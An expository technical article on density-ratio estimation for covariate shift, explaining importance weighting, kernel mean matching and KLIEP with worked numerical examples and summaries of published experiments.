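# Density-ratio estimation for covariate shift: kernel mean matching, KLIEP, least squares and domain classifiers

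## The ratio to be estimated, and why two density estimates are a poor route to it

A supervised learning system fits a model to labeled training examples, then applies it to new inputs. The textbook guarantees assume that both sets of inputs come from the same distribution, but in practice they often don't. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, which statisticians call covariates, differs between training and deployment, while the distribution of the output given the input stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographics while the relation between symptoms and disease stays the same.

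The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of the deployment density to the training density at that input. Its use for covariate shift goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). The ratio is unknown in practice, so the quality of the correction depends on how well we estimate it.

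### Why the ratio corrects the loss

Write p(x) for the training density of the inputs and q(x) for the deployment density. For a fixed model, let L(x) be its expected loss at input x, averaged over the outputs that can occur there. Under covariate shift L is the same function in both settings, because the outputs at a given x follow the same distribution. Then

deployment loss = ∫ L(x) q(x) dx = ∫ L(x) [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) dx = E_p[w(x) L(x)], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

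The middle step multiplies and divides by p(x), and the last step rewrites the result as an average over training inputs. Averaging w(x) times the loss over the training examples therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss. Feng and Tian (2024) derive the same identity from the joint distribution of inputs and outputs in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides on covariate shift. The ratio of the two joint densities splits into w(x) and a ratio of conditional densities, which equals one under covariate shift. If the relation between input and output also changes, the conditional ratio no longer cancels, and unlabeled inputs carry no information about it.

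Dividing by p(x) requires overlap, which means p(x) must be positive wherever q(x) is positive. If a kind of input appears in deployment but never in training, no weighting of the training examples can make up for its absence. Feng and Tian call an infinite ratio "not fixable in general".

The available data are usually a set of labeled training examples and a set of unlabeled deployment inputs. One could train directly on deployment data if enough of it were labeled, and the problem has no general solution without any deployment data. Estimating w(x) uses only inputs, with one sample from p and one from q. The training sample may be the labeled examples with their labels ignored, or a separate unlabeled batch, as in the set-up of Liu and colleagues.

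### A small example, and what weighting costs

Suppose inputs fall into three cells.

| Cell | Training share p | Deployment share q | Ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

If a model has an average loss of 0.1 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.6 in C, its training loss is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.18. Its deployment loss is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.38, more than twice as high, because half of the deployment inputs fall in C, where the model is worst. Multiplying the three terms of the training loss by 1/3, 1 and 5 gives the deployment loss.

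Weighting makes the estimated loss noisier. Of 100 training examples, about ten lie in cell C, and those ten now carry half of the total weight. If every example's loss has the same variance, a weighted average of n examples is as noisy as a plain average of (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ² examples, a number called the effective sample size. Since the true weights average one under p, the effective sample size is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is 0.6 × 1/9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 ≈ 2.87, of which cell C contributes 2.5, so 100 examples have an effective sample size of about 35.

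Continuous inputs can add a further difficulty. Let the training inputs follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the deployment inputs N(1,1). The constants in the two densities cancel and

w(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2 + x²/2) = exp(x − 1/2).

The ratio is 0.61 at x = 0, 1.65 at x = 1 and 12.2 at x = 3. Overlap holds everywhere on the line, but the ratio has no upper limit. The mean squared weight is e ≈ 2.72, so 100 examples have an effective sample size of about 37. This average loss is about the same as in the three cells, but here a rare training input far to the right can outweigh dozens of others. Much of the theory assumes that the ratio is bounded, or that it is unbounded but known exactly. Liu and colleagues argue that both assumptions frequently fail in practice.

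Whether weighting is worth the noise it adds depends on the model. Shimodaira showed that the density ratio is asymptotically the best weight when the parametric model is wrong, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. Uniform weights are best when the model is right. For example, a straight line fitted to a straight relation estimates the same line wherever the inputs lie, so weighting only adds noise. If the relation is curved, the best line depends on which part of the curve matters. At moderate sample sizes, the best weighting lies between uniform weights and the full density ratio, and Shimodaira chose it with an information criterion, a score that estimates the expected loss from the data.

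Errors in the weights affect the final model. For a bounded loss, Feng and Tian show that the deployment loss of the model trained with estimated weights ŵ exceeds the best achievable loss by at most a sampling term plus a constant times the average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)| over the training inputs. The sampling term vanishes as data grow. They concede that the bound may be loose, but it does show that the accuracy of the weights matters at the training inputs.

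### Estimating two densities and dividing

The obvious way to get ŵ is to estimate p from the training inputs, estimate q from the deployment inputs, and divide one by the other. This is the plug-in route, and its usual tool is kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump on every sample point and adds up the bumps. With Gaussian bumps in d dimensions the estimate from n points is

p̂(x) = [1 / (n(2πσ²)^(d/2))] Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)).

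The function k is the Gaussian kernel, a similarity score between two inputs. It equals 1 when the inputs are identical, 0.61 when they are a distance σ apart, and about 0.01 when they are 3σ apart, where σ is the kernel width.

Almost every method, plug-in or direct, depends heavily on that width. *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) fits the ratio directly as a sum of Gaussian kernels in a one-dimensional test with 200 training and 1,000 deployment inputs. The estimate is too peaked with a width of 0.1 and too flat with a width of 1.0. Cross-validation, which scores each candidate width on data held out of the fit, picks 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the variant of the method.

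In the Gaussian example, we can calculate exactly how much the plug-in estimate flattens the ratio. If both widths are fixed at 0.5 and the samples grow without limit, each density estimate converges to the true density blurred by the bump, with variance 1.25 instead of 1. The estimated ratio then converges to exp((x − 1/2)/1.25), which is 7.4 at x = 3, whereas the true ratio is 12.2. Narrower bumps reduce this bias but make the estimate noisier. If the two densities have separate widths and the training density gets the narrower bumps, p̂ falls off faster than q̂ away from the data, so the estimated ratio grows without limit there, regardless of the true ratio.

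Division then magnifies errors in the two estimates. In the three-cell example, if a separate unlabeled batch puts C's training share at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the weight on C doubles from 5 to 10. The same absolute error in A's training share, 0.55 instead of 0.6, moves its weight only from 0.33 to 0.36. An error of 0.05 in the numerator, 0.45 instead of 0.5 for C's deployment share, changes C's weight by only a tenth. The largest errors come from small denominators, in regions where the true weights are large and already dominate the average. If the hundred labeled examples include the expected ten from C, giving C a weight of 10 raises the weighted loss of the model above from 0.38 to 0.68. Rescaling the weights to average one reduces the loss to 0.45, still well above 0.38.

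(Had the wrong share come from the labeled hundred themselves, the errors would have cancelled, since five examples at weight 10 count for as much as ten at weight 5. Smoothed density estimates on continuous inputs offer no such exact cancellation.)

Density estimation also degrades quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. For a density with bounded second derivatives, the course notes *The curse of dimensionality* bound the mean squared error of a kernel density estimate by a constant times n^(−4/(4+d)). By the notes' calculation, which ignores differences in the constants, matching the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension takes 251 points in two dimensions, 3,981 in five and 63,096 in eight. The same formula gives about four billion in twenty. So many points are needed because an accurate estimate at x requires sample points near x, and in many dimensions a neighborhood of fixed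 size is nearly always empty.

The ratio can be much simpler than either density. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues tested estimators on a version of the Gaussian example with up to twenty dimensions, in which only the mean of the first coordinate shifts. The true ratio is exp(x₁ − 1/2) in any number of dimensions, because the other coordinates cancel. The plug-in route still has to estimate two full densities, and its error rose sharply with the dimension. Feng and Tian make the general point that a ratio can be simpler than its densities, and add that two jagged densities can have a smooth ratio. If q is a rough density p multiplied by a gentle tilt, q is as rough as p, but their ratio is only the tilt.

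The plug-in approach, which estimates both densities and divides them, solves a more general problem than necessary, because infinitely many pairs of densities share the same ratio. In *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009) cite what they call Vapnik's principle, the advice to avoid density estimation because it is often harder than the task it is meant to serve. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes direct estimation of the ratio as the prevailing paradigm, and *KMM-CP* (2026), a method for building prediction sets under covariate shift, avoids kernel density estimates because of the curse of dimensionality.

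The one exception is when both densities are known to belong to an exponential family (a class of parametric distributions that includes the normal). Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2010) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Density Ratio Estimation* that separate estimation is then the best of three methods, followed by a logistic classifier trained to tell the two samples apart, and then by fitting the ratio directly using Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the Gaussian example, someone who knows that both variances are 1 needs only the two sample means, a and b, to get ŵ(x) = exp((b − a)x − (b² − a²)/2). When the assumed family is wrong, direct fitting beats both other methods. We don't know the correct parametric family for patient records or photographs, so the exception seldom applies to them.

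### Kernels as a space of functions

Direct estimators also use kernels, but Feng and Tian warn that the word has a different meaning there. In density estimation, a kernel is a bump shape that mainly has to be non-negative and integrate to one. In the direct methods, it is a symmetric similarity function whose matrix of pairwise similarities must be positive semidefinite for any finite set of points, which lets the similarities act as inner products between vectors. The Gaussian meets both definitions. A box-shaped bump, equal to 1 up to distance 1 and to 0 beyond, works for density estimation but not as a similarity function of this kind, because its matrix for the points 0, 1 and 2 is not positive semidefinite.

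A kernel of the second sort generates a space of functions called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. It contains every weighted sum of bumps, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ k(x, cⱼ), and the limits of such sums. The inner product of two bumps is defined as the similarity of their centers. "Reproducing" refers to the rule f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, which says that the value of a function at x equals its inner product with the bump centered at x. Averaging both sides over the training distribution p gives E_p[f(x)] = ⟨f, μ_p⟩, where μ_p is the average bump, called the mean vector of p, so μ_p alone determines the average of every function in the space.

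In the three-cell example, let k be 1 for two inputs in the same cell and 0 otherwise. A function in the space is then a list of three numbers, and the mean vectors are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the training distribution and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for deployment. With a Gaussian kernel the space has infinitely many dimensions, but the mean vector is no harder to estimate, because we only have to average the bumps over a sample. The calculation uses no densities and no division.

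Liu and colleagues point out that if a kernel is bounded, so is every function in its RKHS. The Gaussian kernel is bounded, but the ratio exp(x − 1/2) is unbounded on the whole line, so it lies outside the Gaussian RKHS. An estimator restricted to this space can at best approximate the ratio over the range where the data lie.

### Weights at the training points, or a function

Importance weighting needs only one weight for each of the n training examples. Kernel mean matching (KMM) returns only these n weights, chosen so that the weighted mean vector of the training data matches the mean vector of the deployment data. Three other direct methods return a function ŵ(x) that gives a weight at any input: the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) and domain classifiers, which learn to tell deployment inputs from training inputs.

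The difference hardly matters for a single training run. It matters when new training examples arrive, because a list of weights has no entries for them, and it matters more when someone has to choose the kernel width. Cross-validation scores an estimate on held-out inputs, and a list of weights for other inputs has no values there to score. One also can't just pick the width that gives the final model the best cross-validation score because, as Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues explain, covariate shift biases that score too, and correcting the bias requires the weights being estimated.

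## Kernel mean matching

Huang, Smola and colleagues introduced kernel mean matching in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (2006), and Gretton, Smola and colleagues returned to it in the book chapter *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* (2009). The idea is that weights that match the two mean vectors should also match the two distributions.

### Why equal means imply the right weights

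Suppose for the moment that we know p and q exactly. KMM then seeks a function w(x) ≥ 0, with E_p[w(x)] = 1, that minimizes the distance

‖E_p[w(x) k(·, x)] − μ_q‖.

Any such w turns p into another distribution, w(x)p(x). The true ratio turns p into q and brings the distance to zero, so it is always a solution. Whether it is the only solution depends on the kernel.

With a poor kernel, incorrect weights can also bring the distance between the mean vectors to zero. Suppose the inputs −1, 0 and 1 are equally common in training, and let k(x, x′) = xx′. The mean vector then captures only the ordinary average of the inputs. If half of the deployment inputs are 0 and half are 1, their average is 0.5, and the true weights are 0, 1.5 and 1.5. But the weights 0.75, 0 and 2.25 give the same average, so they also bring the distance to zero.

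With a universal kernel, two different distributions cannot have the same mean vector. A kernel is universal if its RKHS contains functions as close as we like to any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. The Gaussian kernel has this property. If two distributions differ, some continuous function f has different averages under them, with a gap of D, say. Because the kernel is universal, the RKHS contains a function g that stays within D/8 of f everywhere. Replacing f with g moves each average by at most D/8, so the averages of g still differ by at least 3D/4. The average of g is the inner product of g with the mean vector, so the two mean vectors must differ. Only q can therefore have the mean vector μ_q, and, assuming overlap, matching it forces w(x)p(x) = q(x).

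The results above apply to exact distributions. With finite samples, even the true weights leave a gap between the two means, and Huang and colleagues stress that closing this gap does not guarantee weights near the true ones. In *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching Under Covariate Shift*, Yu and Szepesvári derive error bounds whose rate depends on the kernel's capacity and on the regularity of the relation between input and output.

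### The quadratic program

In practice we have training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and deployment inputs z₁, …, zₘ. Write β for the list of n weights. Replacing both mean vectors by sample averages and expanding the square gives

‖(1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ k(·, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(·, zⱼ)‖² = (1/n²) βᵀKβ − (2/n²) κᵀβ + constant,

where K is the n × n matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xₗ), and κᵢ = (n/m) Σⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ). The constant involves only deployment inputs, so it has no effect on the choice of β. Multiplying the rest by n²/2 leaves the problem that KMM solves:

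minimize ½βᵀKβ − κᵀβ, subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B for every i, and |(1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ − 1| ≤ ε.

The vector κ measures how many deployment inputs lie near each training input, and its term favors larger weights on training examples that have many deployment inputs nearby. The matrix K measures how close the training inputs are to one another. Its term penalizes large weights on similar examples, so ten similar examples share the weight that a lone example would receive. If no constraint binds, the solution satisfies Kβ = κ. At every training input, the weighted sum of kernels centered on the training inputs then equals the rescaled sum of kernels centered on the deployment inputs. This is close to matching two kernel density estimates, but without dividing one by the other.

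The cap B limits how much a single example can count. When the weights average one, their mean square can't exceed B, so the effective sample size is at least n/B. The cap introduces bias wherever the true ratio is larger than B.

The tolerance ε is needed because the true weights average exactly one over the whole distribution but generally not over a sample. In the three-cell example, the average of 100 true weights typically differs from one by about 0.14 through sampling alone. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest an ε of the order of B/√n.

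Their own experiments used B = 1000 and ε = (√n − 1)/√n. For 100 examples, this allows a mean weight from 0.1 to 1.9, so the constraints barely restricted the weights, which depended almost entirely on K and κ.

### The three cells again

Suppose 100 training examples match the training proportions exactly, with 60 in cell A, 30 in B and 10 in C, and the kernel is 1 within a cell and 0 across cells. For an example in A, the entry of Kβ is the total weight in A, and the entry of κ is 100 times A's deployment share, or 20. The equation Kβ = κ therefore requires total weights of 20 in A, 30 in B and 50 in C. Dividing each total evenly among the cell's examples gives weights of 1/3, 1 and 5, which are the true density ratios.

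With the cap B = 3 and ε = 0, the ten examples in C can supply at most 0.3 of the total weight, 0.2 short of C's deployment share. Because the weights must still average one, the missing 0.2 goes to A and B. With this kernel, the objective is the sum of the squared errors in the three shares, which is smallest when A and B each take 0.1. The shares become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the weights become 0.5, 1.33 and 3, so capping C's weight raises A's by half.

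Loosening ε to 0.2 avoids that by letting the weights average 0.8, so A and B can keep their true weights while C stays at the cap. The table shows the weighted loss under each set of weights, rescaled to average one, for the earlier model with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Its true deployment loss is 0.38.

| Setting | Weight in A | Weight in B | Weight in C | Estimated loss | Effective sample size |
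|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap not binding | 0.33 | 1 | 5 | 0.38 | 35 |
| B = 3, ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 3 | 0.29 | 63 |
| B = 3, ε = 0.2 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 51 |

Both capped versions buy a larger effective sample with a loss estimate that is too low, though still well above the unweighted 0.18.

In this example, the objective depends only on the total weight in each cell, not on how it is divided among the examples there. Giving a weight of 50 to one example in C and zero to the other nine therefore fits exactly as well as spreading the weight evenly. A cap of 5 on each weight would exclude the uneven solution, but a cap of 1000 does not. A small penalty on the sum of squared weights would select the even solution. With a Gaussian kernel, no two distinct inputs are perfectly interchangeable, but close neighbors nearly are, so a milder version of the problem remains.

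### No weights elsewhere, and n² similarities

KMM returns a list of weights rather than a function, so we have to solve the whole problem again for each new training example, with an extra entry in κ and an extra row and column in K.

To get weights for new inputs, one can fit an ordinary regression from the training inputs to the finished weights. This works poorly if nearby inputs have very different weights, which the objective allows. A cleaner way is to write the weights from the start as a weighted sum of kernel functions, βᵢ = Σₗ aₗ k(xᵢ, cₗ), with a modest number of centers cₗ, and solve for the coefficients aₗ. The objective is still quadratic, there are fewer unknowns, and the result is a function that gives a weight for any input.

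The size of K is the more pressing limit in practice. With 5,000 training examples, K has 25 million entries, which is manageable. With 100,000, it has ten billion, which take up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each, and a general-purpose solver has to process the matrix many times.

Sampling-based versions draw small subsets of the training data, solve KMM on each and average the results. The kernel matrices for ten subsets of n/10 examples need a tenth of the storage of the full K in total, but small subsets can lose overlap with the deployment data. If we divide the 100 examples of the three-cell problem into ten groups of ten, about a third of the groups will contain nothing from C, and no example in those groups can correctly receive the weight that belongs to C. Splitting the deployment sample is safer, although it doesn't shrink K. As long as no constraint binds and K is invertible, the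 solution is linear in κ, so averaging the weights from equal blocks gives the same answer as using all the deployment inputs at once.

Wen, Greiner and Schuurmans took a different route in *Correcting Covariate Shift with the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm* (2015). The usual solver, projected gradient descent, adjusts all n weights at once and then moves them back to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints. Each step costs on the order of n² multiplications. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm changes the weights through one training example at a time:

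1. Find the training input where the current weighted sample falls furthest short of the deployment sample, as measured by the two sums of bumps.
2. Shrink all existing weights by a factor 1 − ρ and give the freed share ρ to that example.
3. Update the scores of the other examples, which takes a single column of K.

The weights stay non-negative with a fixed total throughout, so no projection is needed, and a step costs on the order of n. With ρ = 1/t at step t, every pick counts equally, and the procedure coincides with kernel herding, an existing method for choosing a few points that represent a distribution. (This simple form drops B and ε, which Wen and colleagues say one can easily put back.)

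On the three cells, herding picks C, B, A, C, B, C, A, C, B, C. After ten steps it has chosen A twice, B three times and C five times, which matches the deployment shares exactly. But examples within a cell have tied scores. If the program always breaks ties in favor of the first example on its list, three training examples get all the weight, and the effective sample size is 2.6. Spreading the weight evenly within each cell gives the same objective value and an effective sample size of 35.

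Wen and colleagues observed a version of this with a Gaussian kernel. They ran projected gradient descent and two variants of Frank–Wolfe on 128 training and 128 deployment points in one dimension. The methods reached nearly equal objective values with very different weights, and the lines fitted to the weighted data differed slightly. They knew of no published criterion for choosing among the solutions.

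They then ran 50 trials on each of nine benchmark datasets, with 5,000 training and 2,000 deployment examples drawn from opposite ends of the data's main direction of variation. Frank–Wolfe took 1.1 to 1.3 seconds on average and projected gradient descent 1.5 to 3.3, a modest saving at this size. The quality of the weights is a bigger concern. KMM lowered the deployment loss by 3 to 5% on a7a, a8a and a9a, and by 8 to 20% on a mushroom dataset, depending on the solver. But on three of four datasets from a simulated robot arm, it raised the squared loss to between 1.8 and 7.7 times the unweighted level. Wen and colleagues blame the multiplicity of solutions and the difficulty of tuning the kernel width, which they set to the median distance between training inputs. The severity of the shift probably contributed, since samples from opposite ends overlap little.

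### The original experiments

The 2006 results were far more favorable. Huang and colleagues began with a toy problem borrowed from Shimodaira, in which the true relation is y = −x + x³ plus noise. Training inputs are normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and deployment inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The model is a straight line, which cannot match the cubic but can approximate it decently over the narrow deployment range. Over 100 trials with 100 points in each sample, the line fitted with KMM weights had a lower error on the deployment points than lines fitted with the true density ratio or with Shimodaira's information criterion.

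Next they used a set of 699 breast tumor cases from the UCI repository, a public collection of test datasets. Each case has nine integer features and a label, benign or malignant. They discarded training cases using three kinds of bias and trained a support vector machine (a standard kernel classifier) on the rest. They compared KMM against no weighting and against weights computed from the known selection probabilities.

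One set of experiments biased selection on each of the nine features in turn, keeping a case with probability 0.2 if the feature was at most 5 and 0.8 otherwise. KMM consistently beat the unweighted classifier, and it matched or beat weighting by the known selection probabilities. Results were similar with joint bias, where the chance of keeping a case fell with its distance from the average case. The last experiment selected on the label, keeping benign cases with probability 0.1 and malignant ones with probability 0.9. This cut benign cases from about two thirds of the data to about 18% of the training set. Selecting on the label violates the covariate shift assumption, but KMM still beat the unweighted classifier, and with larger training sets it also beat weighting by the known probabilities. A likely reason is that the features nearly determine the label here (the error rates are a few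 percent), so selecting by label is almost the same as selecting by features. The same result shouldn't be expected where labels are hard to predict.

The broadest test had 23 benchmark experiments, some regression and some classification, again with artificial selection bias. KMM had the lowest error in 13, tied with weighting by the known selection probabilities in four, and had higher error than that method in six. In a technical report of the same title, Huang and colleagues count 16 wins from the same numbers. Several margins are too small to mean much, such as 0.280 against 0.282 on German credit data with a reported spread of 0.004, but others are large. On computer activity data, the normalized squared error was 10 without weights, 4.0 with the known probabilities and 1.9 with KMM. On aircraft control data, the known probabilities gave clearly lower error than KMM, 0.7 against 1.2.

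KMM had a lower average error than the unweighted model in all 23 experiments, although Huang and colleagues found no improvement on datasets with smaller samples, where weighting leaves too little effective data. They also reported gains on gene-expression data. For 102 prostate samples measured on 12,600 genes, with training cases selected by label, KMM came very close to the known probabilities over 500 random draws.

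### How estimated weights can beat the true ones

Estimated weights can do better than the true density ratio because they can adjust to the particular training sample we drew. The true ratio is the right correction only on average over all possible training samples.

Suppose the 100 training examples contain 63 from A, 32 from B and only 5 from C. (Five or fewer come from C in about 6% of samples.) The true weights 1/3, 1 and 5 give C a total weight of 25 instead of the 50 needed. The estimated deployment loss of our model is 0.24, or 0.30 after rescaling the weights to average one. If the deployment sample has the right shares, KMM raises the weight of each example from C to 10, which restores C's share to one half and recovers 0.38. Survey statisticians do much the same when they reweight respondents to match known population totals. KMM's adjustment reduces the effective sample size to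 about 19 because five examples now carry half the weight.

The technical report shows more generally that if the expected loss L(x) lies in the RKHS with norm at most C, then the weighted training loss, averaged over the possible labels, differs from the average loss on the deployment sample by at most C times the remaining distance between the two mean vectors. This bound holds for any weights, even those far from the true ratio. Because KMM minimizes that distance on the available samples and the true ratio does not, KMM can give a better estimate than the true ratio. Label noise adds a further error, which grows as the effective sample size shrinks.

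The comparison also favored KMM because the researchers computed its weights using the same deployment inputs on which they then tested the model. KMM was thus fitted to those exact points, whereas the true ratio depends on the distribution they came from. This is legitimate when all the deployment inputs are available in advance, as with a fixed batch of patient records, but some of the advantage should disappear on new inputs.

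Even well-estimated weights help little with some models. Gretton and colleagues found that kernel mean matching gave the largest and most consistent benefits when the learning algorithm returned a model simpler than the data might suggest. This agrees with Shimodaira's result that weighting helps when the model is wrong. Fitting a straight line to a cubic is therefore close to the most favorable case for weighting.

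### Selective matching for prediction sets

The most recent development of the method, *KMM-CP* (March 2026), uses the weights for conformal prediction instead of training. Conformal prediction gives each input a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. It scores a model on held-out calibration examples and picks the threshold that would have covered 90% of them. Under covariate shift these examples need weights, which *KMM-CP* computes by KMM, with the calibration set in place of the training sample.

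The paper bounds the coverage error, the difference between actual and intended coverage, by a sum of two main terms and a smaller third one. The first is proportional to the distance between the mean vectors, and the second to one over the square root of the effective sample size. The third allows for how well functions in the RKHS can approximate the relevant probabilities. KMM minimizes the distance directly but controls the effective sample size only through the cap, here B = 30.

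When overlap is poor, the two terms conflict, because matching deployment inputs that have few calibration neighbors takes extreme weights. The selective version of the method therefore gives up on some deployment inputs. Each zⱼ receives a selection value sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the program minimizes

‖(1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ k(·, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ sⱼ k(·, zⱼ)‖²

over both β and s. The weights obey the usual cap, the mean of β must lie within ε of the mean of s, and the mean of s must be at least τ, which the experiments set to 0.5. If a fifth of the deployment inputs fell in a new cell D with no calibration examples, ordinary KMM with ε = 0 would have to spread that fifth over the other cells. The selective program sets s to zero in D instead. In a second stage, the method discards inputs with sⱼ below 0.2 and runs ordinary KMM on the rest. It makes no prediction for the discarded inputs.

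The experiments covered five datasets of small molecules, with labels such as toxicity or activity against HIV. The deployment set was the 15% of molecules whose structures lay farthest from the average. KMM used 64 features from the trained neural network. The table shows the average gap between actual and intended coverage, over targets from 50% to 90%. The weights compared with KMM's come from a logistic domain classifier and from kernel density estimates in eight dimensions.

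| Dataset | No weights | Classifier | Density estimates | KMM | Selective KMM | Molecules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutagenicity) | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 71% |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 0.409 | 0.073 | 0.103 | 0.053 | 0.015 | 58% |
| BBB-Martins (blood–brain barrier) | 0.424 | 0.396 | 0.329 | 0.319 | 0.213 | 60% |
| hERG (cardiac toxicity) | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 77% |
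| HIV (antiviral activity) | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 62% |

*KMM-CP* claims a reduction of more than half in the coverage gap. Averaged over the five datasets, selective KMM's gap is 55% smaller than that of the density estimates, but it is measured only on the molecules the method kept, which are easier to correct for. Ordinary KMM covers every molecule, so it gives a like-for-like comparison. Its average gap is 19% smaller than that of the density estimates and 36% smaller than the classifier's, and it beat the classifier on four of the five datasets.

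Every method failed on the blood–brain barrier penetration dataset, which had only 305 calibration examples. Sets intended to contain the right label 90% of the time did so 72% of the time with ordinary KMM and 69% with the selective version, even after it dropped two fifths of the molecules. The optimization took from about 6 minutes on the smallest dataset to 50 minutes on the largest, where 6,169 calibration molecules produce a matrix of 38 million entries.

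## KLIEP: fitting the ratio by Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), which Sugiyama and colleagues introduced in 2007, fits a function ŵ(x) rather than a list of weights. The deployment density is q(x) = w(x)p(x), so a good estimate ŵ(x) should make ŵ(x)p(x) close to q(x). *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses KLIEP to reweight old survey data, fitting a separate ratio for each combination of the categorical variables.

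### From a divergence to two averages

KLIEP measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to ŵp, which is zero when the two densities agree and positive otherwise:

∫ q(x) log [q(x) / (ŵ(x)p(x))] dx = ∫ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] dx − ∫ q(x) log ŵ(x) dx.

The first term on the right doesn't involve ŵ, so we can drop it. Minimizing the divergence then means maximizing the average of log ŵ(x) over deployment inputs, which we can estimate without knowing either density.

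The divergence in the other direction, from ŵp to q, would not work as well because it equals E_p[ŵ(x) log(ŵ(x)/w(x))], which still contains the unknown ratio w. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) considered this alternative in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, a longer version of the original paper, but did not obtain a simple optimization problem from it.

Maximizing the average of log ŵ needs a constraint, because doubling ŵ everywhere adds log 2 to the objective. The constraint comes from the fact that ŵ(x)p(x) is supposed to be a density. It must integrate to one, so ŵ must average one over the training distribution. With training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and deployment inputs z₁, …, zₘ, the problem is

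maximize (1/m) Σⱼ log ŵ(zⱼ), subject to (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1 and ŵ ≥ 0.

The objective uses only the deployment inputs, and the constraint uses only the training inputs. The objective increases with ŵ at the deployment inputs, but raising ŵ where there are many training inputs means lowering it more elsewhere to satisfy the constraint.

### The three cells

In the three-cell example, ŵ consists of three numbers, a_A, a_B and a_C. If the samples match the true shares, KLIEP maximizes

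0.2 log a_A + 0.3 log a_B + 0.5 log a_C, subject to 0.6a_A + 0.3a_B + 0.1a_C = 1.

To solve this, we subtract λ times the constraint's left side from the objective, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero. For cell A this gives 0.2/a_A = 0.6λ, so a_A = 0.2/(0.6λ). Likewise, each of the other weights is its cell's deployment share divided by λ times its training share. Substituting the weights into the constraint gives (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5)/λ = 1, so λ = 1. The weights are therefore 1/3, 1 and 5, which are the true density ratios.

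If the training sample happens to contain 5% from C instead of 10%, the same calculation gives C a weight of 10. Like KMM, KLIEP thus adapts its weights to the actual training sample. If that sample contains nothing from C, the constraint no longer restricts a_C, and the objective can grow without limit.

### Bumps centered on deployment inputs

For continuous inputs, Sugiyama and colleagues write the ratio as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps,

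ŵ(x) = Σₗ aₗ k(x, cₗ), with aₗ ≥ 0 for every ℓ.

Because the bumps are positive, non-negative coefficients guarantee a non-negative ratio. The centers cₗ are 100 randomly chosen deployment inputs, or all the deployment inputs if there are fewer than 100.

KLIEP uses deployment inputs as centers because the ratio tends to be large where q is large and p is small. Approximating a function takes many bumps where it is large and few where it is close to zero. In the three-cell example, half of the centers would fall in C, where the ratio is 5. If the centers were training inputs, only a tenth would fall in C, and 60% would fall in A, where the ratio is 1/3. In preliminary experiments, using both samples as centers did not improve the results and took slightly more computation.

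Each bump falls toward zero away from its center, so ŵ falls toward zero far from all the centers. In the Gaussian example, the true ratio exp(x − 1/2) keeps rising to the right, but ŵ eventually falls toward zero beyond the last center.

### The algorithm

Write bₗ for the average height of bump ℓ over the training inputs, so that the constraint becomes Σₗ aₗbₗ = 1. Starting from positive coefficients, the algorithm repeats four steps until the coefficients settle:

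1. Increase each aₗ by a small step size times Σⱼ k(zⱼ, cₗ)/ŵ(zⱼ), the gradient of the summed logs.
2. Move the coefficients to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint, by adding a multiple of the bₗ.
3. Set any negative coefficients to zero.
4. Divide all coefficients by Σₗ aₗbₗ, because step 3 may have broken the constraint again.

For the three cells, with 100 deployment inputs, a step size of 0.01 and all weights starting at 1, the initial gradient is (20, 30, 50). Step 1 therefore gives weights of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, whose training average is 1.26. Step 2 changes them to 0.86, 1.13 and 1.44. None are negative, so steps 3 and 4 change nothing. Further passes move the weights toward 1/3, 1 and 5. The gradient at those values is (60, 30, 10), which is proportional to the training shares, so step 2 exactly undoes step 1 and the weights stop moving.

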